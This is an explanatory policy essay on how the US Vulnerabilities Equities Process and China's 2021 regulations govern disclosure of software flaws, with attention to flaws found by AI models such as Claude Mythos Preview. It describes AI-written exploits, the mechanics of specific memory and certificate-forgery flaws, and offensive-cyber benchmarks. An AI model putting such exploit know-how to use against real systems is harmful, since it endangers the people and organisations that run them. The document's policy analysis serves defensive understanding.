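# Vulnerability disclosure rules and the sharing of AI cyber findings between the United States and China

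## What an AI cyber finding is and why a state might withhold it

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of software or hardware about a security flaw so that the maker can fix it before someone abuses it. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets a person do what the system should forbid, such as reading a stranger's files or taking over a server without a password. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence services all look for such mistakes, and not all of them tell the maker what they find.

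An AI cyber finding can be a software flaw that an AI system found, or a measurement of how well AI systems find and exploit flaws. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose or keep the flaws they hold, and China's 2021 regulations direct reports of flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Both sets of rules date from a time when finding a serious flaw could take a skilled person weeks. AI systems now find flaws in large numbers, and governments have begun to test how well those systems can hack. Hospitals, banks and ministries in both countries run much of the same software, so what one government learns would often be useful to the other, for protection or for attack.

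The best-documented source of such findings is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release to the public. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. The company gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. None could be Chinese, because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from all its models (Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen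 Cyber Defense?*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a wider access programme for vetted security professionals.

### The life of one flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the model on the source code of FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. The researchers put the code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, the model found a flaw that had been in FreeBSD for 17 years.

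The mistake is in the part of the system that shares files over a network. One routine copies data from an incoming message into a 128-byte space in memory, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. The only length check allows up to 400 bytes, so a sender can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting memory that controls what the machine does next.

A vulnerability is a weakness, and an exploit is working code or a method that uses it. The model wrote an exploit for FreeBSD that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of the server without an account. The exploit also showed how serious the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw harmless from reading the code, because compilers often place a guard value in memory to catch this kind of overwriting. FreeBSD's settings add the guard only to functions that hold arrays of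 characters, and this buffer held integers. Software makers want this kind of proof because it helps them decide which reports to handle first, but attackers would want it too.

At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. (Usage varies. Mosk reserves the word for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public. The wider sense suits states better, since a state may hold a flaw for years and never use it.)

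CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the next steps. The finder reports the flaw to the maker or, where necessary, to a coordinator who passes the report on. The maker checks the report, ranks it against others in the queue, and prepares and tests a fix. After publication, the people who run the affected machines still have to install the fix, a step that outsiders tend to forget.

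A published flaw normally receives a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-4747. The CVE Program authorises organisations to issue these numbers, including Microsoft, Apple and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Mosk counted 2,099 vulnerabilities of Chinese firms published between October 2025 and September 2026 and found that 94% had a CVE number. Information about published flaws therefore already crosses the border in large quantities, and the hard cases arise before publication.

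A published flaw is still dangerous while some machines lack the fix, and is then called an N-day. The fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half. The two exploits that the team describes in detail each took a day or less and cost under $2,000. The team acknowledges that, because the flaws were old, the model may have drawn on information about them from its training data. It doubts this, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

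Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing details only after a fix or an agreed delay, usually 90 days. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the company may add 14 days for a maker that is making progress, aims for seven days when attackers are already using a critical flaw, and generally waits another 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. For example, when the trade site Help Net Security published *Anthropic* (2026) in May 2026, the makers of wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, had already patched a flaw that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, but the technical details were still private.

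The 90-day delay is a custom that people do not always follow. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may publish a flaw after 45 days if the maker does not respond, whether or not a patch exists. Findings can also stay secret for longer than 90 days, as the security firm VulnCheck pointed out in June 2026 about ten of Anthropic's. In China, part of the custom is law. Mosk notes that the 2021 rules prohibit researchers from publishing a flaw's details before a fix is available.

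### Equities

If an American intelligence agency finds a flaw in an operating system that runs on hospital computers in Ohio and Sichuan and on office computers in both countries' armies, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. If it tells the maker, the resulting patch protects the Ohio hospital, but it also protects the Chinese army's computers, which the agency might otherwise have read. If it keeps quiet, it has a way into those computers, but the Ohio hospital remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. These competing government interests are called the equities in a flaw, and a decision to keep the flaw secret is called retention. A Chinese intelligence service that found the flaw first would face the same choice between protecting Chinese computers and keeping a way into American ones.

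Limited disclosure does not work well. The agency could privately warn American hospitals to switch off the affected feature, but it would have to tell thousands of administrators. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) cautions that secrets are more likely to leak when many people share them. It also notes that long delays do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may find the flaw on their own. A single agency can have reasons both to disclose flaws and to withhold them. The National Security Agency co-wrote this guidance (NSA, 2026), but it also collects foreign intelligence from computer networks and so has its own reasons to want some flaws left open.

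When two rival states consider what to share, it matters whether a flaw is reported to the product's maker or to the other government. A patch from the maker protects the Sichuan hospital without any message from Washington to Beijing. Telling Beijing directly about the unfixed flaw would add little protection and would give Chinese services time to use it against Ohio. The two kinds of report are harder to separate when the maker is in the other country. If an American reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the Chinese state will probably learn of it soon, because the 2021 rules give the manufacturer two days to inform the MIIT.

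### Four kinds of finding

A government can share some parts of a finding and withhold others. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, for example, releases details in stages. Before the company has told a maker about a flaw, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a short string computed from the report. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, and Anthropic cannot later substitute a different text that fits it. Once the report has gone out, the company adds the flaw's severity, and it names the product when the disclosure period closes. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). A hash proves little on its own, since the document behind it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admit, but it lets a finder show afterwards what it held and when.

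Details of an unfixed flaw are the most dangerous thing to share. The receiver can use them to protect its own systems, but also to attack anyone else who runs the product. The sender loses whatever access the flaw gave it, exposes its own users until a patch arrives, and cannot take the information back. Even a partial description can help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate, and they withheld even the product's name because no patch existed. That seems prudent, because anyone with a similar model would have known which product to search for flaws.

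A notice that a fix is urgent concerns a flaw for which a patch already exists. On 1 June 2026, according to its *US CERT Current Activity* (2026), CISA added a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, on evidence that attackers were using it. The flaw's number dates from 2024. Such a notice tells the receiver which of many pending updates to install first, which becomes more useful as the gap between patch and attack shrinks. CISA (2026) warns that AI may shrink that gap further and has ordered federal agencies to rank their patching by risk. The sender gives up no secret flaw, but a warning that attackers are using a flaw implies that the sender saw them do it, and a careful reader may guess how. If the sender's own operators rely on the same N-day, they also lose access once the receiver patches it.

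Aggregate figures give the number of flaws someone has found, reported or fixed, without identifying them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws and reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects; it knew of patches for 629. A receiver can see from these totals that repair lags far behind discovery and can plan staff and money accordingly, but cannot use them to attack anything. The sender's loss is less obvious, because it comes from what others can infer. Working mostly from public records of disclosed flaws, Mosk estimated that Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms. Mosk also looked for signs in the records that China had tightened its disclosure policy after April and found none. A government that published totals for its own discoveries would let others draw similar inferences, and totals broken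 down by product would come close to identifying targets.

A capability finding measures how well an AI system finds or exploits flaws, as distinct from the flaws themselves. Anthropic's researchers publish some, such as *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and governments publish others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, uses ExploitBench, an exercise that scores the share of attack goals a model achieves. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's best public model 40.7, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 21.4. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

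A receiver learns from numbers like these how long its defenders have before such tools spread, and whether its own models are behind. The sender reveals its strength or weakness, and perhaps how it tests, but it need not share any particular flaw. That changes when the results come from hunting for real zero-days. Carlini and colleagues turned to this because their standard tests had become mostly too easy for Mythos Preview, and because a model may have memorised the answers to old problems. Their results contained unfixed flaws, so the team could publish its claims but not the evidence, and it acknowledged that outsiders would find some of its claims hard to verify. Governments that wanted to compare results on their most capable systems could have the same problem.

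There is little doubt that each state's interest in secrecy would stop it from sharing details of an unfixed flaw in a product that both countries use. It is less clear whether secrecy would also block the other three kinds (urgent-fix notices, aggregate figures and capability findings), and the answer may differ between the two countries. Company rules and regulations could also stop a finding from being shared, even if no intelligence service wanted to withhold it. Anthropic's own rules exclude Chinese firms, and the 2021 regulations forbid sharing a flaw's details with any overseas organisation except the maker.

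## How the US government decides to disclose or keep a flaw

When a US agency learns of a flaw that the product's maker does not know about, it is supposed to describe the flaw to other agencies through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Some of these agencies break into foreign networks, and others protect American ones. A board of their representatives then decides whether to tell the maker. The current rules are in a charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, which the White House published on 15 November 2017. One annex remains classified.

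### From the NSA's own judgement to a published charter

Before 2010, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decided whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Jason Healey (2016), a Columbia University researcher who interviewed officials with a class of graduate students, found that the NSA weighed the intelligence it stood to gain or lose but did not have to consult anyone outside the agency. There was little need to consult others during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment and the NSA could exploit a weakness in it without leaving American companies exposed. Once everyone used the same or similar products, keeping a flaw secret could leave those companies exposed too.

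President George W. Bush called for an equities process in 2008, and a written policy followed in 2010. The U.S. government released a redacted version, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), after a lawsuit. The policy covered flaws that the government or its contractors discovered and flaws that companies or foreign allies passed on. The NSA chaired the review board. For three years agencies did not follow the policy, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the computer security newsletter Zero Day. Michael Daniel, who later ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told the newsletter that the NSA had reviewed the flaws it held without bringing them to the National Security Council, where the White House coordinates security policy.

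In 2013, NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, and President Obama appointed a group to review it. The group recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed quickly and use them only rarely and briefly, for high-priority intelligence. Obama accepted this in January 2014, and the National Security Council took over as chair of the board.

The public learned of the process only that April, because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, which a large share of the world's websites used. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for two years and had used it to spy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed that it had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Daniel then published nine questions that officials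 ask about a flaw. EPIC, a privacy group, reproduces them on its page *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Most of the questions concern how much harm the flaw could do, how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether someone else will find the flaw. One is whether the government could use the flaw for a short time before disclosing it.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. Some used zero-days in firewalls made by the American companies Cisco and Fortinet. Healey thinks the NSA should have told the companies about the flaws, but he notes that the tools dated from 2013, before the White House took charge of disclosure decisions. The group released more tools in 2017, and other hackers used one of them in two worldwide attacks. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's publication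 that November to concern over those attacks and the government's hoarding of exploits.

### From discovery to decision

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect, although agencies may submit older flaws too. Whichever agency learns of the flaw must submit it. The charter's definition of a vulnerability excludes some weaknesses that attackers can use, such as those in devices that their owners set up badly or that never had any security features.

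The NSA serves as executive secretariat. It receives submissions, alerts the other agencies, arranges their discussions, keeps the records and compiles an annual report. If someone finds a flaw in encryption that the NSA has itself certified, the NSA takes over the flaw and submits it. The charter sets these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it | The agency that learned of it | As soon as practicable |
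| Alert the other agencies | NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Claim an interest, and agree or object | The other agencies | Five business days |
| Try to settle an objection | The agencies with an interest, with the secretariat | Seven business days |
| Decide | Equities Review Board | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Tell the maker, after a decision to disclose | The agency that submitted the flaw | Seven business days, where possible |
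| Reconsider a retained flaw | Equities Review Board | Every year |

The yearly review continues until the board decides to disclose the flaw, or until the flaw becomes public or is fixed some other way. Zero Day reports that if the government learns in the meantime that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, board members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. The Department of Defense participates with the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and the Department of Justice participates with the FBI. The Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of State and the Office of Management and Budget also have seats. The other four members, the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, mainly have systems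 to protect, though Healey points out that Homeland Security also contains law-enforcement agencies that may want to use a flaw. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council, and in Healey's account of the process after 2014, an appeal could go as far as the president.

The charter's list of criteria is longer than Daniel's nine questions and is divided under four headings. Under defence, officials ask how widely the product is used, what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw, how much damage that could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. They also ask whether a patch would help attackers, who can study it, more than it would help users. Under intelligence, law enforcement and operations, they ask what the flaw has already yielded, whether it works against high-priority targets and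 whether they could get the same information another way. The other two headings cover the harm to relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

The government assigns no weights or scores to these answers. The default is to disclose the flaw unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using it. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate such risks. Microsoft may know how many customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or bank machines.

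The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and silence. It can share advice on protection without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, tell the maker indirectly, or inform American and allied government bodies at a classified level. The charter does not list private notice to a rival government as an option, so China would ordinarily learn of a flaw only from the maker's patch.

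### Flaws that the board does not review

Flaws that are already public do not enter. An agency can therefore go on using an N-day, and the board has no say.

The charter also makes two exceptions. One covers flaws that an agency cannot freely disclose because of an agreement with a partner, such as a nondisclosure agreement with a company or a memorandum of understanding with a foreign government. The other covers sensitive operations. The details are in the classified annex. An agency that uses either exception keeps its own list of the flaws and reports them to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excepted.

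Nondisclosure agreements matter because agencies buy flaws as well as find them. Zero Day explains that a seller needs such an agreement if it wants to sell the same zero-day to other customers. The exception for these agreements is odd because, if the seller has other customers, other people already know about the flaw, which is usually a reason to get it fixed.

The government can keep a flaw out of review by buying only the use of a tool, as the FBI did in 2016 to open the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to Healey, the FBI did not buy the rights to the underlying flaw and apparently did not understand it. An FBI official said that the bureau therefore knew too little for a meaningful review. The director, James Comey, denied that this was a loophole or that the FBI had shaped its investigation to avoid the process. EPIC quotes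 him as saying that if Apple learned of the flaw, "they're going to fix it and then we're back where we started from". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey that the FBI should have submitted the flaw for review.

Products that few Americans use seem to have been a further exception, at least under the older rules. Healey concluded that the CIA or the NSA could probably have kept a flaw in a Russian air-defence system secret without asking anyone. His other example is a firewall made by the Chinese company TopSec. The Shadow Brokers' files contained several flaws in it, and hardly anyone objected that the NSA had kept them secret. The 2017 charter has no published exception for foreign products, but a flaw in a product rarely used in the United States would add little to the defensive case for disclosure. So the American preference for disclosure mostly concerns products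 that Americans use. It protects Chinese users of Windows as a side effect, but offers much less protection to Chinese users of a Chinese firewall.

### An executive policy

The VEP binds government agencies, but companies and private researchers who find a flaw have no duty to submit it to the process. Anthropic, for instance, can report a flaw to an open-source project without approval from a government board.

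The process is also executive policy, not statute, so a president can rewrite it. The charter originally named the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", to direct the process. In May 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the coordinator's post.

Congress has tried to put the process into law. In May 2017 Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, introduced the PATCH Act. It would have created a review board by statute and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in the chair, giving the lead to a department whose main concern is defence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. In January 2018 the House of Representatives passed a narrower bill that would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report on how it discloses flaws, but the Senate did not pass it.

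Congress enacted a reporting requirement in December 2019. The Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report each year and, under the U.S. Code, publish its unclassified appendix. Zero Day describes this requirement as the only part of the process that is law. The administration must also notify the committees if it changes the policy, but it does not need their consent.

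### One flaw kept and one disclosed

EternalBlue is an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Windows miscalculated the size of a list, so, as with the FreeBSD flaw, an incoming message could overwrite memory and give an attacker control. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported, from interviews with former officials, that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years. Some officials had wondered early on whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but the exploit brought in exceptional intelligence.

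The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the EternalBlue exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began spreading between unpatched machines, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals turned patients away, and in China it hit universities and payment systems at petrol stations. NotPetya, which used the same exploit among other methods, followed in June. It destroyed data in Ukraine and paralysed companies elsewhere, including the shipping line Maersk. The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

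Earlier disclosure might not have prevented all of this. When WannaCry struck, a patch had been available for 59 days, and the victims had not installed it. But if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, many more machines would have had the fix, and the stolen tool would have been much less useful. The officials who kept the flaw secret had to judge how likely someone else was to find it, but someone stole the finished exploit from the NSA and didn't need to find the flaw independently.

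In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, began using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Microsoft's March 2017 patch fixed one of the flaws involved. Symantec thought that Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an NSA attack, so using a flaw against a capable opponent can reveal it to them.

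In January 2020 the NSA disclosed a flaw in how Windows checks certificates, the digital credentials that show who runs a website or who wrote a program. In the type of encryption concerned, a certificate's owner has a secret number *d* and multiplies a standard starting point *G* on a curve by *d* to get a public key, *Q = dG*. Nobody can feasibly work back from *Q* to *d*. Windows checked that the public key matched that of a trusted authority, but not that the certificate used the standard starting point. A forger could therefore match the authority's public key *Q* without knowing *d*, by using *Q* itself as the starting point and 1 as the secret number, because *Q* = 1 × *Q*.

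With such a certificate, an attacker could pass off malicious software as a trusted company's or impersonate a secure website. The NSA told Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January 2020 and, for the first time, publicly credited the agency. Outside researchers had produced working forgeries within about two days. The reasoning behind the decision to disclose is not public, but the charter's criteria would have weighed strongly in favour of it, because the flaw affected current versions of Windows, which American agencies and companies use everywhere, and undermined the checks they use to tell genuine software from fake.

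### How many flaws the government keeps

The most quoted figure comes from the NSA, which said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA told them, and the NSA had kept the rest for national security reasons. Healey notes that the figure leaves out products neither made nor used in the United States. A senior NSA official later explained that the retained share also left out flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in outdated software.

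A more serious objection is that the 91% figure doesn't show when the NSA disclosed the flaws. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in November 2015 that, according to current and former officials, the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the makers. If EternalBlue had never been stolen and the NSA had disclosed the flaw behind it after five years of use, that flaw could still have counted toward the 91%. Some disclosures also come too late to matter. When the FBI first told Apple about a flaw, in April 2016, Apple replied that it had fixed the problem nine months earlier.

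Healey estimated how many flaws the government held. He started with a budget among Snowden's documents, which gave the NSA $25.1 million to buy flaws in 2013. At what he considered realistic prices, that would buy about 44 flaws in commercial products that the United States or its allies made or used. If the NSA disclosed 91% of them, it would keep about five. He assumed that the NSA found about as many flaws itself and that other agencies bought about as many again, which brought the total kept to 15 a year, or 45 with a generous margin of error. Assuming lower prices, he got 75 a year, or 225 with the same margin. He concluded with moderate confidence that the government kept dozens a year before 2014.

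Healey was highly confident that the number of flaws the government kept was in the single digits for the years after 2014. His estimate rests largely on press reports that the White House reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept about two. A former National Security Council staff member who had worked on the process later cited the same figure, which Healey took as a good sign, though not proof, that the figure was right.

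From these rates Healey estimated, with moderate confidence, a total stockpile of dozens, and he found it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60. The estimate depends heavily on how long a secret flaw remains useful. Healey assumed that half of the unused ones become worthless within about a year. At that rate, an agency that adds *n* flaws a year ends up with about 1.4*n*, so even 40 a year would give a stock of under 60. But Zero Day cites a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, of one seller's collection, in which flaws generally lasted seven years or more. If government flaws lasted that long, 40 a year would eventually give a stock of about 280. Five a year would give only 35, so the total could still be in the dozens if Healey is right that the government adds fewer than ten a year. His estimate also leaves out weapons systems, exploits for flaws already public, and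 foreign products that Americans do not use, and it describes the government in 2016, before AI systems could find flaws in bulk.

The only official count covers fiscal year 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden released around January 2025, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. About a quarter of the disclosures therefore concerned flaws that the government had held since an earlier year, which fits the objection to the 91% figure. The government has not made public how long it had held them.

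Nobody can work out a disclosure rate from this count, because the number of flaws kept is missing. The 29 disclosures would mean about three newly kept flaws if the board still disclosed 91% of new submissions, but 29 if it disclosed only half. Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws the makers had patched, but the intelligence agencies replied that they do not collect that information. No appendix for a later year appears to be public, and Zero Day found none for the years before 2023, although the law reaches back to 2018.

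### Critics and defenders

Critics object mainly that agencies with an interest in keeping flaws decide in secret, and that nobody on the board represents the public. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that outsiders do not know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. EPIC adds that when the government withholds a flaw, outsiders cannot tell whether the board approved the decision or never saw the flaw. In one child-abuse investigation, the FBI used a flaw in the Firefox browser to break into as many as 1,300 computers, and the government would not say whether the flaw had gone through the process. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them.

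Officials who ran the process reply that the government cannot reach some targets without secret flaws. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit and the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, wrote that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (reprinted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Daniel has called the idea of vast stockpiles "just not accurate". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, told Healey that the agency never took these decisions lightly, but conceded that it might once have leaned towards offence. The NSA has told Congress that when it keeps a flaw, it looks for other ways to protect American systems. It could, for example, watch foreign communications for signs that someone else has found the flaw, but this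 would not help a hospital in the hours after a worm like WannaCry appears.

Some former intelligence officers think the process discloses too much. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued in 2016 that it was pointless, because there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese services used the same zero-days as American ones. On that view, disclosure deprives the United States of a source of intelligence and leaves its opponents' tools intact. Symantec later found that Buckeye, a group linked to China, had used the same flaw as the NSA. This weakens the argument somewhat, though Buckeye may have used the flaw only because the NSA had used it first. Inglis told Healey that even if the overlap is small, the NSA's staff are not the smartest people on the planet, and the process exists to check the agency's power against other national priorities.

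Healey judged the process excellent but in need of more openness and fewer loopholes. His evidence came largely from people who had taken part in it. He has since become less sure that the preference for disclosure will last. In 2025 he told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) called for changes to the process because AI is about to produce far more flaws.

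## How China's 2021 rules bring flaws to the state

China's 2021 rules tell companies and researchers what to do with a flaw and never mention the intelligence services by name, whereas the Vulnerabilities Equities Process binds American agencies but not companies. The MIIT issued the rules on 12 July 2021 with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

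Before the 2021 rules, the Chinese state learned of a flaw only if its own people found it or someone chose to report it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describe how the state had already begun to collect more flaws. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to hacking contests abroad, where they had won large prizes for breaking into widely used products, and the makers could then fix the flaws. The head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". But companies could still keep quiet about flaws in their own products, whether they found the flaws themselves or heard of them from outsiders, until the 2021 rules made them tell the MIIT.

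### Who has to report

Published accounts disagree about who must report within two days. Paganini (2021) wrote in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations* that ethical hackers must do so, while The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* put the duty on vendors. The legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) put it on network operators. That reading would bind most companies in China, since almost every company runs a network.

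*Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), another Atlantic Council study, reprints all 16 articles of the rules in a machine translation. Article 7 sets the two-day limit, which applies to "network product providers", the companies that supply hardware or software. Article 8 requires network operators to check and fix flaws in their own systems, but not to report them to the MIIT. Articles 6 and 10 encourage anyone else who finds a flaw, including an independent researcher, to tell the maker and the state.

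Lawyers who summarised the rules in 2021 read them the same way. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the two-day report only among the duties of product providers, and the law firm Garrigues puts it under suppliers' obligations. Yin and colleagues may have confused two separate duties. By their account, the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report flaws to the authorities, but they mention no two-day limit for those reports.

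A maker's report must give the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how far that harm could spread. Article 7 does not require an exploit, so someone who wanted to use the flaw would have to write one from the description, which a skilled person can often do. The rules also set no minimum severity, so as written they require makers to report even trivial flaws. Scott and colleagues doubt that the MIIT can handle the volume of reports.

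Researchers have no duty to report, but their findings usually reach the MIIT anyway. If a researcher tells a Chinese maker about a flaw, the maker must report it to the MIIT within two days. A foreign maker with no business in China seems to have no such duty, because Article 2 limits the rules to providers within Chinese territory. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a foreign company with offices or customers there. Cary and Del Rosso think the rules cover any company doing business in China, and they found several foreign firms on a list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial products to the MIIT.

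Most software contains parts that someone else wrote, and the rules are also vague about flaws in these parts. A maker that finds such a flaw must notify the supplier immediately. It must also send the MIIT "the relevant vulnerability information", but the article does not specify whether this includes the supplier's flaw. Cary and Del Rosso assume it does, which would require companies to report flaws in the products they use as well as those they make. Scott and colleagues suspect the government left such points vague on purpose so that it can enforce the rules when it suits.

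### Limits on publishing and selling

Article 9 bars people who find or collect flaws from publishing them before the maker has provided a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must discuss it with the maker and report to the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which assess the case and publish the information themselves. When a fix exists, the finder must publish it along with the flaw. Finders may not exaggerate the danger or publish details of flaws in systems that an operator is running, and during major national events they need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish any flaw. They also may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreign parties other than the maker.

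A finder's main way to press a slow maker for a fix is to threaten to publish the flaw after the usual 90 days. China's ban on early publication removes that threat. Article 7 requires the maker to organise repairs promptly, but the maker can still take longer, and the state already has the report during the delay.

Summaries of the rules often make the bans on sales and exploit tools sound broader than they are. The Record describes Article 4 as outlawing the collection, sale or publication of information on flaws, but Article 4 forbids doing so "illegally". Some trade is clearly lawful, since Article 7 encourages makers to pay people who report flaws to them, and Article 10 lets organisations run platforms that collect flaws if they register with the MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso write that the rules ban proof-of-concept code, which researchers publish to show that a flaw is real. However, the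 text bans programs and tools made specially to exploit flaws in ways that endanger networks. A researcher could argue that this doesn't cover a harmless demonstration, but few would want to risk a dispute with the police ministry.

The penalties come from the Cybersecurity Law. According to Duan and Xie's 2021 account, the authorities first warn a maker that fails to report and order it to put things right. If it refuses, or if serious harm follows, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $77,000 at the time), and the person in charge faces one of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. An organisation that publishes unlawfully risks a smaller fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can also close its website or revoke its business licence, which would hurt a security company much more than the fine. Using a flaw to endanger networks can lead to 15 days' detention even when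 it is not a crime. The law has since changed, so these amounts may be out of date. NIAID, an American health institute that tracks foreign regulations, has a translation of a version dated 1 January 2026.

### Alibaba and Log4j

A year after the rules took effect, Scott and colleagues knew of only one case in which the government might have enforced them. It concerned Log4j, free software that other programs use to record what they do. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a severe flaw. An attacker could exploit it on Minecraft game servers by sending a chat message. By some estimates, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. By 9 December Chen was warning Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums, and companies around the world soon rushed to patch it.

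Alibaba had followed the normal practice of coordinated disclosure. But in late December, the press reported that the MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information. The company had apparently failed to tell the ministry about the flaw promptly.

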